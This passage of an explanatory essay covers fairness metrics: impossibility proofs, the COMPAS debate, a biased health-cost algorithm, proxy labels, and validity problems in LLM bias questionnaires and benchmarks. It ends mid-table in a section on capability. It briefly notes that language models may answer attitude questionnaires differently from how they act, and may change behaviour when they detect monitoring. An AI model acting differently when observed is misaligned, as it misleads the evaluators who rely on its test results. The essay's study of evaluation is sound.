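3. The number of people with no new arrest is (1 − p)N, so FPR = FP/((1 − p)N).

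Putting these together gives the equation that Chouldechova used:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, this equation generally gives them different false positive rates. The table shows two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, both with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
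| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| High-risk label, new arrest | 300 | 180 |
| High-risk label, no new arrest | 200 | 120 |
| People with no new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17.1% |

The high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of future arrests in each. Yet among people with no new arrest, members of Group A are more than twice as likely to be labeled high-risk. The tool makes two false positives for every three true positives in each group, so Group A, which has more true positives, also has more false positives. Those false positives also come from a smaller number of people with no new arrest.

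Chouldechova proved in this way that a tool with predictive parity can't also have error-rate balance when the base rates differ. The equation allows an exception for a tool that never wrongly labels someone high-risk. Its PPV is 1, so its false positive rate is zero in both groups, and its false negative rates can be equal too.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, using three conditions. The first is strict calibration within each group. The other two extend error-rate balance to scores. One requires people who have the outcome to have the same average score in both groups, and the other requires the same for people who don't have it.

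Let y be the average score of people who have the outcome and x the average score of people who don't. Under strict calibration, the scores in a group add up to the number of its members who have the outcome, so the group's average score is p. This gives

(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

The conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, this is possible only when y = 1 and x = 0, which means the tool predicts every case perfectly. With y = 0.6 in both groups, base rates of 50 and 30 per cent give x values of 0.40 and 0.17, the same gap as in the table.

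Perfect prediction and equal base rates are therefore the only exceptions. When the base rates are equal, a tool can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as a score, although a judge couldn't use that score to distinguish between individuals. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that if all three conditions hold approximately, then either prediction must be nearly perfect or the base rates must be nearly equal. These results apply however the scores are produced, whether by an algorithm or by a judge estimating risk.

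### The COMPAS dispute

These proofs grew out of a public argument about COMPAS, a risk assessment tool sold by Northpointe. COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the news organisation tested the tool. Reporters obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and searched public records for new arrests within two years. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction of a new arrest.

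| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate (medium or high score) | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because it wrongly rated them as higher risk far more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as lower risk more often than Black defendants. Northpointe answered that COMPAS had predictive parity. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp argued that calibration was the correct test and that COMPAS passed it.

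Chouldechova reanalysed the data and found that both sides had described the tool correctly. It was approximately calibrated and had predictive parity at cut-offs of 4 or higher, but it lacked error-rate balance across the range of cut-offs. Because the two groups had different base rates (51 and 39 per cent), predictive parity made some imbalance in error rates inevitable.

The base rates don't explain all of the gaps in error rates, however. For all defendants together, the PPV was 61 per cent and the false negative rate was 37 per cent. If both racial groups had had those figures, the equation would give false positive rates of about 42 and 26 per cent, a gap of 16 points instead of 21, and the 20-point gap in false negative rates would disappear. The impossibility result doesn't rule out this combination, though a real score may not be able to achieve it.

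Chouldechova calculated that equalising only the false positive rates, by lowering the rate for Black defendants to the white level with a PPV of 59 per cent, would make the tool miss about 70 per cent of the Black defendants with a new arrest, up from 28 per cent. She suggests that it may sometimes be preferable to use a different cut-off for each group and give up predictive parity. If both groups had the error rates of all defendants together (32 per cent false positives and 37 per cent false negatives), a higher-risk label would mean a 67 per cent chance of a new arrest for a Black defendant and 56 per cent for a white one. As Kleinberg and colleagues note about scores without calibration, a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat people with the same rating differently according to their group.

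High COMPAS scores were also less predictive for women than for men. ProPublica estimated that 61.2 per cent of men with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5 per cent of women. Northpointe had a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it. A tool can therefore have predictive parity between racial groups but not between men and women.

### Is one of the measures simply right?

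Jacobs and Wallach interpret the dispute as a disagreement about values. Predictive parity means that a score has the same meaning for Black and white defendants, while error-rate balance means that the two groups face similar error rates. Choosing between them requires deciding which matters more, and Jacobs and Wallach object that conducting the debate in mathematics hides this choice from the people it affects most.

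The alternative view is that one measure is correct and the others are misleading. Flores and his co-authors favoured calibration, which educational and psychological testers have long accepted as a standard check for bias. A good argument for this view starts with a court that wants to minimise the total harm from its mistakes. Suppose missing someone who will reoffend is 2.6 times as bad as wrongly labelling someone who won't. (Chouldechova cites estimates from 2.6 to above 15.) The best policy is then to give a high-risk label to everyone whose chance of reoffending exceeds 1/(1 + 2.6), or 28 per cent. If the scores are calibrated, this threshold is the same for every race. If the court equalised the error rates instead, it would have to treat some defendants with the same risk differently because of their race.

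But minimising total harm is a value judgement, because it ignores who is harmed. Chouldechova worked out what unequal error rates could mean for sentencing. If a high-risk label adds 12 months to a sentence, the average sentences of people with no new arrest in two groups differ by 12 months multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants would serve 2.6 months more on average than white defendants. Among those with a new arrest, the difference would be 2.4 months. If the label led to a place on a support programme instead, the same gaps would favour Black defendants, so one measure probably can't be right for both uses.

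Calibration is also too weak to be a complete definition of fairness. A tool that gave every Black defendant in Broward County a score of 0.51 and every white defendant 0.39 would be calibrated on these data, although its scores would depend only on race. Error-rate balance has a similar weakness, since labelling people by coin toss would satisfy it. Anyone who favours a single measure needs to add requirements and defend those as well.

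Critics said ProPublica's cut-off was too low, but Chouldechova still found a substantial imbalance at a cut-off of 7. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a mistake in how the reporters assembled the data, which left too many reoffenders in the sample. Correcting it reduced the overall base rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. The error rates hardly changed, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. The PPV does depend on the base rate, so it would fall from 61 to about 52 per cent if the error rates stayed exactly the same. Both sides also relied on arrests, which are a flawed record of crime.

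Better data could settle these questions, but Jacobs and Wallach are right that people who agreed on every figure could still disagree about which rates should be equal. Their complaint about mathematics is less convincing, because the proofs showed that it was necessary to choose between the two measures. Before the proofs, someone could reasonably have asked Northpointe to satisfy both.

### The same argument in the 1970s

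Hutchinson and Mitchell reconstruct a very similar argument among test researchers half a century earlier. In 1968, Anne Cleary called a test biased if predictions based on it were consistently too high or too low for one group. She compared Black and white students' SAT scores with their grades at three colleges and found little evidence of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they actually got.

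Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could meet Cleary's standard and still select too few people from a group. He proposed that the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, should be the same in each group. COMPAS does not meet the equivalent standard. It gave a medium or high score to 114 Black defendants for every 100 Black defendants with a new arrest, compared with 88 per 100 among white defendants.

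The same year, Richard Darlington expressed these ideas in a common form, using the correlations (ρ) between group membership (A), test score (R) and later performance (Y). Each of his four criteria requires a different value of ρ(A,R). The last column of the table gives that value when ρ(A,Y) is 0.2 and ρ(R,Y) is 0.5.

| Criterion | Required ρ(A,R) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People with equal scores perform equally well on average (Cleary) | ρ(A,Y) / ρ(R,Y) | 0.4 |
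| Score and performance are equally correlated with group (Thorndike) | ρ(A,Y) | 0.2 |
| People who perform equally well have equal scores on average | ρ(A,Y) × ρ(R,Y) | 0.1 |
| Scores are unrelated to group | 0 | 0 |

The first criterion resembles calibration, the third resembles error-rate balance, and the fourth is a form of demographic parity. As the test gets worse and ρ(R,Y) falls, the first criterion, Cleary's, requires a stronger correlation between scores and group, while the third requires a weaker one.

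Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria are incompatible unless the test predicts performance perfectly or performance is unrelated to group. Kleinberg and colleagues found essentially the same two exceptions 45 years later. By 1976, other test researchers had also defined equal opportunity, predictive parity and error-rate balance, though some were only exploring possible measures, not recommending them.

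Several of these researchers reached the same conclusion as Jacobs and Wallach. Darlington wanted to replace "cultural fairness" with an open policy decision about how much accuracy to give up for other goals. In 1976, John Hunter and Frank Schmidt traced the competing definitions to three incompatible ethical positions. The first was to select whoever is likely to perform best, using any information that improves the prediction, including race. The second was to do the same without considering race, even if it would improve the prediction. The third was to give each group a proportional share of places.

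ACT's *Bias in Selection*, a report from an American college admissions testing organisation, found that each definition of bias rested on different values, but still recommended one. It argued for equal opportunity among applicants who could succeed, calling this model intuitively appealing and socially desirable. This seems sensible, because a measure can be the best choice for a particular purpose without being the only correct definition of fairness.

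### Differences and ratios

After choosing which rate to compare, an evaluator has to decide how to express the gap. Fairlearn offers both a difference, the highest group's rate minus the lowest, and a ratio, the lowest divided by the highest. These two measures can rank systems differently on fairness. Suppose two hiring systems select applicants from two groups at the following rates.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
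|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | 60% and 48% | 10% and 5% |
| Difference | 12 points | 5 points |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Rejection rates | 40% and 52% | 90% and 95% |
| Ratio of rejection rates | 0.77 | 0.95 |

System 1 is worse when measured by the difference in selection rates, but System 2 is worse when measured by their ratio, because its second group has half the first group's chance of a job. System 1 is worse again when measured by the ratio of rejection rates, even though that ratio describes the same decisions.

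The percentages have a true zero, so it is legitimate either to subtract or to divide them. The type of scale can't determine which result better represents the amount of unfairness. The difference shows how many people the gap affects. If 1,000 people from the second group apply to each system, System 1 would select 120 more of them if it used the first group's rate, and System 2 would select 50 more. The ratio shows how much smaller an applicant's chances are in the second group than in the first.

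The same choice affects how people describe COMPAS. Black defendants with no new arrest were 1.9 times as likely as white ones to get a medium or high score, and 0.72 times as likely to get a low score, which sounds less dramatic. An odds ratio avoids this problem. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so switching from high scores to low ones only inverts the ratio. Chouldechova found that the odds of a medium or high score were about 2.6 times as high for Black defendants with no new arrest as for white ones, and 1.72 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, number of earlier offences and seriousness of the charge. But odds ratios are harder to interpret, and readers could easily mistake 2.6 for a ratio of probabilities.

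American employment regulators chose the ratio of selection rates. Under the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978, a group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. A lower rate counts as evidence of "adverse impact", although the employer can defend the procedure as job-related. System 1 just passes, and System 2 fails. An employer that selected 98 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of another would also pass, with a ratio of 0.82, even though it rejected the second group at ten times the rate of the first.

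The four-fifths rule lost its main official backing in December 2026. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, approved a final rule to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the commissioners voted 2–1 on December 8. The decision doesn't change Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, under which an employer can still be liable for a selection procedure that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate.

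## Whether fairness metrics measure fairness

To calculate a false positive rate for each group, an evaluator needs to know what happened to each person and which group they belong to. Records of either can be wrong. If the errors differ between groups, the measured gap can be too large, too small or in the wrong direction, even if the evaluator chose a suitable formula. Language models often have no outcome to record, so evaluators score the text a model writes or its answers to a questionnaire. They then have to show that those scores reflect fairness.

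### Health costs as a record of need

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and easier access to appointments. Places are expensive, so many hospitals use software to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

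The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, which outsiders rarely obtain. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs for a year from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

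At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Yet the scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, for instance, costs in the following year were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

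Both findings can be true because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, including transport, work, childcare and distrust of the health system, as well as doctors' prejudices.

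An evaluator could therefore reach three different verdicts on the same set of scores.

| Check | Finding | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those selected automatically | Favours Black patients |
| Calibration for cost | Similar costs at the same score | Roughly fair |
| Calibration for health | Black patients sicker at the same score | Favours white patients |

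The health check is the most relevant, because the programme was meant to help people with the greatest needs. Demographic parity is misleading here because Black patients were sicker on average, with 1.9 active conditions against 1.2 for white patients. To estimate how many places Black patients had lost, the researchers simulated swapping healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until the next pair were equally ill. In the simulation, Black patients' share of automatic selections rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

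They also trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each algorithm scored highest.

| Predicted outcome | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
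| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

These algorithms differed fairly little in accuracy, but the choice of outcome almost doubled the number of Black patients in the top group.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores, so the bias was probably not peculiar to one hospital. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company to replace cost with an index of predicted health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

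In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, cost lacks content validity as a measure of need because it also reflects access to care. A count of chronic conditions is also only an indicator of need. Doctors have to diagnose a condition before it enters the records, so patients who seldom see a doctor may look healthier than they are. If this affects Black patients more, the study underestimated the bias.

### Arrests as a record of crime

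Both sides in the COMPAS dispute tested the tool against new arrests. But police don't arrest everyone who commits a crime, and they arrest some people who haven't committed one.

Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 people, and 300 people in each group commit an offence within two years. Police arrest 80 per cent of the offenders in Group A and 50 per cent of those in Group B. The arrest records list 240 offenders in A and 150 in B, so the measured base rates are 24 and 15 per cent, although the true rate in both groups is 30 per cent.

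Suppose a risk tool flags 60 per cent of the people who offend and 20 per cent of those who don't, in both groups, and police are no more likely to arrest the offenders it flagged than the ones it missed. The tool treats the groups identically on every measure, but an evaluator who relies on arrests would think it treats them differently.

| | True figure in both groups | Measured in Group A | Measured in Group B |
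|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 24% | 15% |
| Selection rate | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 23.2% | 27.1% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 56.3% | 45% | 28.1% |

The tool appears to be unfair to Group B, since fewer of its flagged members are arrested and more of its apparently innocent members are flagged. A developer might respond by raising the cut-off for Group B. But the tool had treated both groups alike, and this change would make it harsher on Group A, which police already arrest more often, than on Group B. Of the two error rates, only the false negative rate is correct, because the same share of flagged and unflagged offenders go unarrested.

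Similarly, a tool trained on these records could give the two groups average scores of 0.24 and 0.15 and be perfectly calibrated for arrests, even though their members are equally likely to offend.

An evaluator can't detect the mistake from the records alone. A measured base rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of offenders whom police arrest, so a measured rate of 24 per cent could come from a true rate of 30 per cent with 80 per cent of offenders arrested, or a true rate of 48 per cent with half of them arrested. The evaluator needs separate evidence about arrest rates, such as surveys of crime victims. As Jacobs and Wallach point out, agreement between COMPAS and another tool that predicts arrests wouldn't help.

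Researchers have often tried to avoid the problem by counting only arrests for violent crimes. Police have less discretion over these than over drug and traffic offences, for which members of racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest. But *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that the likelihood of arrest for a violent crime also varies with the characteristics of the offence, including the offender's race. A racial difference in either direction would distort a comparison of error rates.

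### Construct space and observed space

Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian describe the general problem in *The (Im)possibility of Fairness* (2021). Their *construct space* contains people's true values for the properties that should determine a decision, such as need for care. The *observed space* contains the data used in place of those properties, such as medical costs. Decision-makers care about the construct space but can only see the observed space, so they must make assumptions about how the two are related.

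Friedler and her co-authors describe two assumptions. Under "what you see is what you get", the data represent people roughly as they are. The base rates of 24 and 15 per cent would then reflect a real difference in offending, and a fair tool would treat people with similar records similarly. Under "we're all equal", the groups are essentially alike in the construct space, and any difference in the data comes from how society produced or recorded the data. A fair tool would then select the same share of each group.

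The arrest records are compatible with either assumption. Error rates and calibration can't show which one is correct, because the evaluator calculates them from the observed data. People who share the same values can therefore disagree about whether a tool is fair if they have different beliefs about what the records leave out.

Neither assumption has to hold completely. In the health study, the cost data misrepresented patients' needs, but the two groups' needs also differed, because Black patients were sicker. Selecting the same share of each group would have given Black patients fewer places than the biased algorithm did.

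### Who belongs to which group

Race and gender are also constructs that someone has to define and record, though evaluators usually treat group membership as a plain fact. Obermeyer and colleagues took race from hospital records of how patients identified themselves. They classified patients as Black if they identified as Black, even alongside another race, and as white only if no other race was recorded. They acknowledge that this prevented them from studying people with overlapping identities.

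Race can refer to how people identify, how others see them or where their ancestors came from, and the right definition depends on the question being studied. A landlord who discriminates acts on the race he perceives, so self-reported race could put some of his victims in the wrong group. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that classifies people's gender from photographs. They grouped the faces by skin type instead of race, because skin type is closer to what a camera records.

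Many companies don't know their users' race or gender, so an auditor has to infer it from names, addresses or writing style. Let a and b be the true approval rates in Groups A and B. If a share e of the people labelled A are really in B, a share f of those labelled B are really in A, and these mistakes have nothing to do with the approvals, then

measured gap = [(1 − e)a + eb] − [(1 − f)b + fa] = (1 − e − f)(a − b)

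If two groups have true approval rates of 60 and 40 per cent, and a quarter of the people labelled as belonging to each group actually belong to the other, the measured rates are 55 and 45 per cent. The gap falls from 20 points to 10. The ratio of the rates rises from 0.67 to 0.82, so a lender that fails the four-fifths rule would seem to pass it.

If errors in the inferred group labels are related to approval, the measured gap can also be too large. Suppose Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and 60 per cent of Group A is approved. Half of Group B lives in a poor district and has an approval rate of 30 per cent; the other half lives elsewhere and has a rate of 50 per cent. Nobody from Group A lives in the poor district. An auditor who infers group from address would label the district's residents as B and everyone else as A. The measured approval rates would be 30 and 56.7 per cent,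 a gap of almost 27 points, when the true gap is 20. An auditor therefore can't assume that inferred labels understate the gap.

### Stereotype benchmarks for language models

Many early tests for stereotyping used pairs of sentences that differed only in the group they mentioned or in what they implied about it. A language model got a worse score if it assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues audited four benchmarks built from contrasting sentences. The title refers to a test item about whether an exchange student's liking for Norwegian salmon would affect their choice of extracurricular activities, and it is hard to see what harm a model could do by getting this wrong.

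The audit also found spelling mistakes, missing words, comparisons between groups that weren't comparable, and sentence pairs that differed in more than one way. If a pair changes both the group and the grammar, a model's preference for one sentence might have nothing to do with the group. Some benchmarks applied American norms to English speakers everywhere. These faults affect content validity, and adding more pairs with the same faults wouldn't correct them.

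Other researchers asked whether bias scores predict what a system does in use. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2021), Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared the bias in a system's internal representations of words with its bias when performing a task, such as detecting hate speech. Across hundreds of trained models, they found no reliable correlation that held for all the tasks and languages.

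Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, cite earlier research showing that measures based on generated text also disagree with one another. Sometimes the scoring software is biased. They cite a finding that tools for detecting toxic language flagged speech from minority groups twice as often as other content. An evaluator who used such a tool to compare a model's replies to different groups might measure the tool's errors instead of the model's behaviour. Desai and colleagues found that a popular bias score ranked models much as reasoning benchmarks did, which suggests that the problem persists beyond the early benchmarks.

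### Do models that agree with sexist statements behave in sexist ways?

Some evaluators give language models the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure people's attitudes. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested whether questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality are valid for models. They gave 17 models a standard questionnaire on each subject and compared the scores with the models' behaviour on a related task.

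| Construct | Questionnaire | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 22 statements, such as "Women are too easily offended" | Write 48 reference letters, half for women and half for men |
| Racism | 8 questions about Black people's position in society | Recommend neighbourhoods to white and Black users, in 200 requests |
| Morality | 30 items on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity | Give advice on 227 dilemmas |

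The researchers first checked reliability by making changes that shouldn't affect the answers. They replaced a colon with a question mark at the end of the prompt, reversed the order of the answer options, or reworded the items without changing their meaning. The next table gives the percentage of answers that stayed the same, averaged over the 17 models.

| Change | Sexism | Racism | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|
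| Different punctuation | 92% | 89% | 88% |
| Reversed answer options | 65% | 62% | 58% |
| Reworded items | 57% | 62% | 63% |

Rewording can slightly alter what a statement means, and the 144 people in a comparison group changed some of their answers too. Most of the models were within the human range. Changing answers when the options are reversed is a clearer failure, because reversing them has little or no effect on people. On the sexism questionnaire, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 per cent of its answers after the reversal, while the larger Qwen 2.5 14B kept 91 per cent. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, kept all its answers on the racism questionnaire when the punctuation changed and none when the order was reversed. This would happen if it chose answers by their position in the list.

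The questionnaires did seem to pass a test of convergent validity. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a rank correlation of 0.47), as people do. Models that scored higher on respect for authority also tended to score higher on benevolent sexism, the protective, condescending kind (0.43), and those that scored higher on concern for fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). The evidence is thin, though. With 17 models, a rank correlation has to be nearly 0.5 to be significant at the 5 per cent level in a two-sided test, so none of these correlations is significant, and several of the models came from the same families.

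The questionnaire scores matched behaviour much less closely. Correlations between questionnaire and task were weakly positive at best for all three constructs, and negative for sexism and racism, so the models that looked less prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to show more prejudice in the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash got a low sexism score on the questionnaire, but its reference letters had the most gender-stereotyped language of the 16 models. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not.

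The behavioural measures also have problems. To score the letters, the researchers counted words from five lists and calculated how much the odds of each kind of word differed between letters for men and women. A score of 1 means no difference, and higher scores mean more stereotyped language. The list of "communal" words, which are stereotypically female, includes *warm* and *caring* but also *her* and *him*, though not *his*. English uses *her* where it would use either *him* or *his* for a man, so letters about women score as more communal for purely grammatical reasons.

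The effect could be considerable. Take two 300-word letters that are identical except for their pronouns, each with ten other communal words. If one has *her* 12 times and the other has *his* ten times and *him* twice, the communal odds ratio is

(22/278) / (12/288) = 1.9

Averaging this with the ratios of 1 for the other four lists gives a sexism score of 1.18 for a pair of letters with no stereotyping. The models' actual scores ranged from 1.42 to 1.75.

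The housing task's score is the difference between the average quality of the neighbourhoods recommended to white and Black users, based on income, rent, unemployment and similar statistics. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the score rose with model size, from 0.86 to 1.83, 2.66 and 3.21 across the four models. Gemma 3 1B scored 0.01. A model needs information about a city's neighbourhoods to steer anyone towards the poorer ones, so part of this trend may reflect better information about neighbourhoods rather than more prejudice. The harm to a Black user who gets worse recommendations is the same either way. The score is therefore easier to defend as a measure of discriminatory behaviour than of racist attitudes, which the questionnaire is meant to measure.

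Because of these flaws, the negative correlations don't prove that the questionnaires rank models backwards. The comparison also included only 16 models, and newer ones have since overtaken all of them. But using a questionnaire score as evidence of how a model will behave requires a positive correlation with behaviour, and Jung and colleagues didn't find a convincing one.

### Defining unfairness before measuring it

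Truong and colleagues think that many of these failures have a common cause, which is that evaluators choose a metric before deciding what would count as unfair. They propose that an evaluator should first specify three things:

- the harm or benefit that people receive from the system's output;
- the *morally arbitrary factors*, such as race or dialect, that shouldn't affect who receives it;
- the *morally decisive factors*, such as need or expertise, that can justify a difference.

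A system is then fair if people who are alike in the decisive factors have the same prospects whatever their arbitrary factors. In symbols,

F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

where F is the distribution of the harm or benefit b, s and s′ are any two values of the arbitrary factors, and d is any value of the decisive ones. Some familiar measures are special cases. If b is a high-risk label and d is whether the person reoffends, the condition becomes error-rate balance. If everyone has the same d, it becomes demographic parity. The formula thus makes evaluators state the moral assumption that distinguishes one metric from another.

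Truong and colleagues apply the scheme to three metrics for stereotyping in generated text. The first finds the words that distinguish descriptions of a marginalised group from those of a dominant group. The second changes one word in a prompt, such as *baker* to *accountant*, and compares how positive the model's completions are. The third adds up emotional ratings that psychologists have assigned to individual words.

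Each of the three measures misses something that another might catch. A measure of positive and negative sentiment may not detect patronising praise, and a list of emotional words ignores context. The results are also on different scales, with no threshold for deciding when a difference is serious. Truong and colleagues point out that the threshold should depend on the use. An offensive reply rate of 1 per cent might be tolerable in a general chatbot but not in one that offers mental health support.

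All three metrics treat any difference between groups as unfair. But if a model writes gloomier stories about janitors than about office workers, the stories might reflect real differences in pay and hours. Deciding how much of the difference in tone is justified would require evidence about the jobs and a judgement about whether fiction should reflect those conditions.

The scheme doesn't settle which factors are decisive, which can be the hardest part. For example, a company may consider it fair to give paying subscribers better service, but poorer people are less likely to subscribe. Truong and colleagues suggest reducing such correlations or setting a limit beyond which the factor no longer justifies a difference. They also recommend consulting the people affected and recording the reasons for each choice. These steps would make disagreements easier to see, but people with different values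 could still complete the scheme in incompatible ways.

### When the same treatment is wrong

Sometimes a model makes a mistake by treating groups alike. American law requires men, but not women, to register for a possible military draft, so a model that gives both the same answer about registration is wrong about one of them. A benchmark that only checks whether answers change with gender would reward this error.

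Angelina Wang and colleagues tested ten models on such cases in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), using 16,000 questions in eight sets. They measured two abilities, recognising when groups should be treated differently (*difference awareness*) and treating them differently only when appropriate (*context awareness*). According to Truong and colleagues' summary, capable models were good at context awareness but often failed at difference awareness. The findings also contradicted those of popular fairness benchmarks. Wang and colleagues warn that existing methods for reducing bias may backfire, which is plausible if those methods teach a model to ignore group membership.

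Difference awareness involves both questions of fact and questions of value. An evaluator can look up who is subject to the military draft, but whether an insult is more harmful when aimed at one religious group than at another is a moral judgement. A single score would combine mistakes about the law with disagreements about ethics, so the two kinds of question need separate scores.

The same issue affects the housing task. Truong and colleagues cite research suggesting that some users may be better served by areas with strong support networks for their minority group. A model that recommended such areas to the right users could suggest poorer neighbourhoods to Black users and be scored as racist. However, the users in Jung and colleagues' study gave only their race, the city and whether they wanted to rent or buy. Recommending areas on the assumption that these users wanted to live among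 people of their own race would be stereotyping.

### What an imperfect metric can still detect

Evaluators need not wait for a perfect metric. Obermeyer and colleagues say there is no single, precise way to measure health, yet they found a serious bias and greatly reduced it. Their conclusion holds despite the flaws in their data because the likely errors would make the gap in chronic conditions look smaller. For errors to account for that gap, doctors would have had to overcount Black patients' illnesses by about a quarter relative to white patients'. Barriers to care make undercounting more likely, and Black patients were also sicker as measured by blood pressure and blood sugar.

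An evaluator can use the same reasoning when the direction of the error is unknown, provided its size has a known limit. The measured base rates of 24 and 15 per cent have a ratio of 1.6. If other evidence showed that police arrest offenders in one group at most 1.2 times as often as in the other, whichever group that is, the true ratio must be between 1.33 and 1.92, so Group A would still have the higher rate. In the original example, the arrest rates of 80 and 50 per cent also have a ratio of 1.6, which is just enough to explain the whole gap.

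Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus recommend a more general version of this check in *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020). They suggest modeling how the data came about, including unmeasured influences, and testing how much the conclusion changes as those influences get stronger. The model may be wrong too, since several causal explanations can fit the same data, but its assumptions are at least open to criticism.

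This defence works best for large gaps and for metrics whose errors people understand. It offers little support for the attitude questionnaires, where even the direction of the relationship with behaviour is in doubt. It also supports findings of unfairness much better than findings of fairness. If 40 per cent of the people in each inferred group are misclassified at random, a true gap of 20 points in approval rates is measured as 4 points, which an auditor could easily dismiss as too small to matter.

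## What a capability is and what a benchmark observes

Evaluators have to infer a model's capability from its performance. An evaluator can give a model 1,000 mathematics problems and count how many it solves. The count describes the model's performance, meaning what it did with those problems on that occasion. Its capability also covers problems that nobody has given it. Most test questions have a right answer, which makes capability look easier to measure than fairness, but evaluators still have to make this inference.

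### Capability as a disposition

A wine glass can be fragile without ever breaking. Philosophers call fragility a *disposition*, a stable property defined by what an object would do under certain conditions. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that capabilities are dispositions too. An engineer can measure fragility by striking glasses of the same kind harder and harder and recording how often they break. In the same way, an evaluator can keep an AI system fixed, make its task harder and record how often it succeeds. This gives a function:

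p(v | π, θ)

Here v is the behaviour of interest, such as a correct answer, and p is its probability. π stands for the features of the task that affect the outcome, and θ for the properties of the system. A capability is how p changes as the demands in π change while θ stays fixed.

The evaluator doesn't need to know how the system works inside, but does need evidence that the chosen features cause success or failure. For example, the colour of the hammer would be useless for measuring a glass's fragility, even if the heavier hammers all happened to be red.

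A user's claim that a harmful request is justified, or a sign that someone is monitoring the conversation, can change what a system is inclined to do without changing how hard the task is. Voudouris and colleagues call the way behaviour changes with such incentives a *propensity*. A model that always refuses to explain how to make explosives has a low propensity to do so, but it may still be able to, in which case an evaluator who counts its refusals as failures would underestimate its capability.

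### An example from arithmetic

Voudouris and colleagues illustrate the idea with multi-step arithmetic problems. They suggest that success might depend on the number of steps, the number of digits and the amount of carrying. An evaluator can count all of these before testing any system, then generate problems with many combinations of them and test each combination repeatedly.

The success rates below are invented. They show how two systems might respond to longer problems when digits and carrying stay the same.

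| Steps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95% | 94% | 90% | 30% | 1% | 62% |
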